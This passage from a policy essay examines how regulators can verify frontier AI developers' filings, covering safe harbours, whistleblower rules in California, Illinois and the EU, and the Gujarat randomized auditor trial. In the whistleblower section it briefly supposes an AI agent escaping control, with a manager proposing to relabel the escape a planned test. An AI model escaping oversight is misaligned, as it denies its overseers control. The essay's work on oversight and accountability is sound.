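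*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, recommends a safe harbour that protects companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests a bond that developers would pay in advance and get back in stages if they participated in good faith. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose money without anyone having to sue it. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

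The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can shield negligence. Suppose a developer ignores a known fault in its monitoring for months, and one of its agents then injures someone. If reporting the injury promptly gave the developer full immunity, the victim would get no compensation, and other developers might conclude that reporting accidents costs less than preventing them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations.

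This is a strong argument against blanket immunity but a much weaker one against limiting how others can use the report, as the Moran bill would do for government penalties. Under such a limit, the victim could still sue using logs and testimony. It therefore seems reasonable to grant immunity for near misses that a developer reports promptly, but only limit the use of the report once somebody has suffered harm. A developer that deliberately conceals part of an incident should lose both protections.

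### Whistleblowers

An employee can expose a false filing even when all its numbers are consistent. If a developer declares 26 days of training instead of 79, the people who ran the chips will know. An engineer may have seen a manager's message proposing to call an agent's escape a planned test.

A lie becomes riskier as more people know about it. If ten employees know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. That is more than twice the chance needed with a $600 million penalty. With 50 employees, the chance rises to 64%. The real chance may be much lower in a close-knit team, because colleagues influence one another.

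The AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool for people with professional ties to a model developer, such as engineers and contractors. According to Help Net Security, they can write in any EU language and use a secure inbox to answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. The inbox is useful because someone may at first report only that a figure is wrong, and an official will want to ask which data centre it left out. The AI Office also has a general complaints tool and a channel for firms that build on another company's model, but neither is anonymous.

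Officials can still reveal a source by accident. If only three people have seen a certain spreadsheet, asking the developer for it narrows down who talked. The Commission could instead request a wider set of records that includes the spreadsheet. It should also test the tip like any other evidence, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also bars developers from using contracts to silence these employees, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Illinois General Assembly adopted much the same rules. Under the Illinois rules, the developer must update the employee every month on its investigation, and employees can also use the Attorney General's Workplace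 Rights Hotline.

These protections suit incident reports better than compute figures. Both laws define covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster and knows that a model passed 10^26 operations may not be covered. General whistleblower laws might protect that engineer, but someone deciding whether to risk their career would want more certainty about being protected.

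New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it also has no protection for employees who do so, according to the Canary Institute's post.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat trial

An outside auditor can check filings more systematically than a whistleblower can, but may hesitate to criticise a paying client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

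Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify those who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors had presumably not taken all their readings.

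The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits and usually within a couple of weeks.
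- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of those plants too, without warning the plants' auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

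The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. It didn't eliminate them, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, against 14% when the colleges measured. Firms that audited plants under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the incentives changed the firms' behaviour rather than merely attracting more honest auditors.

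The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst plants released cleaner waste water. But the share of readings within the limits barely rose, which Duflo and colleagues link to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate audit.

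The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but no group of plants had the other changes without it. The new system also made no clear difference to missing reports. In each year, about 30% of its plants filed no audit, so an aggregator can't rely on better auditors to deal with developers that never file.

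Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the package in 2015. It now requires that auditors be assigned at random (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*) and that their work be double-checked (J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*).

### What carries over to audits of AI developers

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can decline to rehire one that writes a critical report, which was a central weakness of Gujarat's old audit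 system.

The Illinois audit is also narrow. It checks whether a developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this as compliance with the company's own standards. Incident reports fall under a separate section, and the auditor has no express duty to check the compute figure that determines whether the law covers a model.

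Gujarat's payment system would be fairly easy to copy. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so legislators could let the state collect audit fees the same way, choose the auditor and pay it a fixed amount.

The deterrence condition also applies to auditors, so re-checking their work matters too. Suppose a falsely favourable report brings an auditor $2 million in future business but costs it $15 million in lost work if officials discover it. If officials re-check 20% of audits and catch every false report among them, the expected loss is $3 million, which is more than the auditor gains. If they re-check only 5%, the expected loss is $750,000, which is less than the gain.

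Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, but few firms can competently audit a leading AI developer. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five such developers and argues that, at that scale, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. Re-checking 20% of five audits would mean examining only one developer a year, so it would be better to re-check part of every audit.

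An AI auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex work such as financial auditing. A state could assign an AI auditor for three years, as long as the developer had no say in any renewal.

Re-measurement carries over least well to AI. An engineering college could measure the same chimney again ten days later, but nobody can measure a finished training run again. A second auditor could instead re-run random parts of it or recalculate the total from preserved logs. For an incident, both auditors would largely depend on the same records. Developers will also resist showing their model weights and code to an outside auditor, and re-measurement would require showing them to two.

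Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. An equally accurate audit of an AI developer might change the developer's behavior much less if the worst consequence were a $1 million penalty.

False pollution readings in the trial clustered just below the limit, so an aggregator should look for compute figures that cluster just below a threshold. This requires no new law. Some of those figures may be correct, because some developers will have deliberately kept a model under 10^25 FLOP, which is legal. A cluster therefore shows only which figures to check first. The researchers in Gujarat also had to re-measure the pollution before they could tell that auditors were inventing readings.
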